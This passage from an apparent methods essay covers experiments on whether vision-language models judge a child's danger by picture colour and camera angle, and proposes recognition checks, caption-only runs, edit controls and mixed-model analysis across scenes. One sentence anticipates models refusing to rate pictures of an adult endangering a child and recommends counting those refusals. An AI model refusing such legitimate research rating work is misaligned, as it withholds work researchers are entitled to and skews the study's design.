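A camera's vantage point can affect how people judge an event even after they have read about it. In another of Turner and colleagues' experiments, everyone read a police report about an officer who knocked on a car window and startled the driver, who then accelerated and crashed. Those who then watched body camera footage still rated the officer's intent lower than those who watched dashboard footage (3.09 against 3.63). But the report, as Turner and colleagues describe it, didn't settle what the officer intended,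 so viewers still had a reason to look for evidence in the video.

### Checking that the model recognised the event

A small effect of stakes could also mean that the model couldn't tell pulling from pushing, which is a real risk with still pictures. Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, generated 192 pictures of two people, one in red and one in blue, performing 12 actions such as pushing, carrying and chasing. The person performing the action wore red in half the pictures and was on the left in half. Before the main task, they asked each model which person was performing the action. InternVL3.5-8B was right for 99.4% of the pictures without chasing but for only 1 of the 16 chasing pictures, so they excluded chasing from that model's main results before looking at them.

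The canal test needs a similar check for all eight pictures: "Is the adult moving the child towards the water or away from it?" If a model answers incorrectly for the dim overhead pictures, we can't tell from its ratings of them whether it is using shortcuts.

The check should be done in a separate run, because asking it first could change the rating. In their main task, Abtahi and Maksud asked models whether a sentence matched a picture. Accuracy often fell when they told the models to work out who was doing what before answering.

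A model can pass the check without using what it recognised. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the person performing the action in 99% of pictures and in all of the Japanese sentences that named that person first, but it was only 63.3% accurate at judging whether a picture and a sentence matched. If a model passes the canal check but rates pulling and pushing almost the same, it has a problem with judgement or combining information, not with recognition.

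Some models also favour one answer regardless of the question. LLaVA-OneVision-7B accepted almost every sentence in the matching task. Abtahi and Maksud asked each question twice, with the answer options swapped. For the canal ratings, researchers could reverse the scale in half the runs, so that 0 means very good. They could then average the normal rating with 100 minus the reversed one, so a model that always answers "80" would score 50 for every picture.

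Caption-only runs help locate the source of a failure, as in Yang and colleagues' comparison of text, caption and image modes. The model rates a fixed description, such as "An adult is pushing a child towards a canal", without a picture. If it gives the description 15 and the sunny picture 55, something about the picture is responsible. If it gives both 55, it misjudges the harm to the child even from text alone. People should write these descriptions, because a caption by the model could reintroduce the picture's look with a phrase like "a gloomy canal".

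### Separate questions, with human answers to each

Each meaning of valence needs its own prompt, because colour should affect some answers and not others:

| Question | Should stakes matter? | May colour matter once the event is clear? |
|---|---|---|
| How would this picture make a viewer feel? | Yes | Yes |
| How good or bad is this event for the child? | Yes | No |
| How wrong is what the adult is doing? | Yes | No |
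| Which of these two pictures do you prefer? | No right answer | No right answer |

A model that gives the same rating to the first three questions isn't distinguishing them, even if that rating correlates well with norms. Asking them in one conversation would encourage identical ratings, since a model may keep its answers consistent with earlier ones. Cho and colleagues asked models about one kind of value at a time and had separate groups of people rate morality and grammar.

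Human raters should answer the same questions about the same pictures. Each rater should see only one version of each scene, because someone who sees the canal eight times will guess the purpose of the experiment. Their ratings show whether changing the colour left the stakes unchanged and how far people rely on looks. People tend to evaluate brighter versions of neutral pictures more positively, so colour may have a small effect on their answers even to the question about the child. A model that showed the same effect would match people, but its answers could still be wrong.

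Models may refuse to rate pictures of an adult endangering a child, so researchers should also report refusals for each of the eight versions. If a model mainly refuses to rate the pictures that show a push, the remaining ratings no longer form a crossed design.

### Traces of image editing

An image editor that makes a warm picture dim may also smooth the faces or move the adult's hands. If only the dim pictures go through the editor, the measured effect of colour will include any effects of these other changes. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) avoids this by regenerating its ordinary pictures with the same image model that made the altered ones.

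Researchers can also measure the side effects and subtract them. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, studied how much VLMs rely on a cue when they say whether an object is present. They define reliance as

error after an edit that makes the cue misleading − error under a matched control.

To measure reliance on the surrounding scene, researchers erased an object from a picture, left the things that usually appear with it, and asked the model whether the object was there. The control used the same edited picture but asked about an unrelated object that was also absent. In the canal test, the equivalent measure would be the change in rating when the editor makes a warm picture dim, minus the change when it redraws the warm picture without altering the colour.

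In Mohammad and Younis's tests on two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Reliance measured on edited pictures predicted which of nine other models would be fooled by real handwritten stickers (a rank correlation of 0.93), so results from edited pictures can carry over to ordinary photographs. But models that relied heavily on the surrounding scene didn't tend to rely heavily on text in the picture. Researchers should therefore report the effects of colour and vantage point separately instead of combining them into one score for "looks".

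*Text-to-image models reveal specific color-emotion associations* reports that image generators link particular colours with particular emotions. It would therefore be safer to generate both actions in the same neutral light, then apply identical colour changes to both.

Vantage point is harder to edit because an overhead view shows things that were hidden at eye level, and the editor has to invent them. Filming one 3D scene with two virtual cameras avoids this problem. Tetteh and Fleming used four. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) shows that rendering makes a large crossed design possible. Its 23,040 images combine 8 shapes, 12 hues and 10 surface patterns, each in 24 settings that vary the pose, viewpoint, lighting and background. However, they show simple objects, and rendered people may look less natural than photographed ones.

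Researchers can run two further checks on the finished pictures. The first is whether an edit changed only what it was meant to change. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the pixels that an edit changed, to confirm that replacing seagulls with pigeons left the background unchanged. In the canal test, only the two figures should differ between the pulling and pushing pictures. The second check is whether simple properties reveal the condition. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for texts meant to evoke six emotions. A classifier that used only shallow features, such as the proportion of nouns, identified the emotion 27% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. For tests like the canal one, a classifier could try to tell harm from rescue using the thirteen image properties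 that Redies and colleagues measured. Accuracy well above 50% on new scenes would mean that the pictures' looks still predict the stakes.

Many pictures will fail these checks. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports rejecting more than a third of the altered pictures generated for its counting questions because they were ambiguous or low-quality, or didn't show the intended change.

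### Many scenes, treated as a sample

One canal scene can't show how a model judges scenes in general, because the child in that picture may seem to be smiling, or the model may associate canals with holidays. The test needs many scenes, such as a child near a hot stove, a cyclist at a junction and a dog on thin ice, each in all eight versions.

The analysis should treat these scenes as a sample from all those the researchers could have used. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain how to do this with a mixed model, which estimates the average effects and how much they vary from scene to scene. If *S*, *V* and *C* stand for stakes, vantage point and colour, each coded as +1 or −1, this equation reproduces all eight of Model B's ratings:

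rating = 50 + 10S + 5V + 15C + 5(S × C)

The coefficient for colour is 15 because going from −1 to +1 changes the rating by 30. A mixed model lets the coefficients vary by scene, so colour might have a coefficient of 20 for the canal and 8 for the stove. It then estimates the average of each coefficient across scenes, with an error that reflects how much the scenes differ.

The number of scenes limits how precise that average can be. Suppose the effect of colour varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the average is then 12 / √4 = 6 points with 4 scenes and 12 / √36 = 2 points with 36. Running the same 4 scenes a thousand times wouldn't reduce that 6-point error. Judd and colleagues show that the same limit applies to human raters. With only a few pictures, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a ceiling, which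 can be well below 100%. They cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 people or items for them to judge.

Prompt wording needs similar treatment, since asking how "good or bad" an event is might give a different result from asking how "fortunate or unfortunate" it is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as samples, but not models, because researchers usually choose models deliberately. If a model's answers vary from run to run, researchers should also collect several answers for each picture and wording.

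Finally, researchers should compare people and models in points on the rating scale, not in standard deviations. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), models often give less varied answers than people, which can make standardised effects artificially large. Suppose colour changes both people's and a model's ratings by 4 points, but the standard deviation is 20 for people and 5 for the model. The standardised effects are then 0.2 and 0.8, so the model would appear to rely on colour four times as much as people do, even though colour changed its ratings by the same amount.
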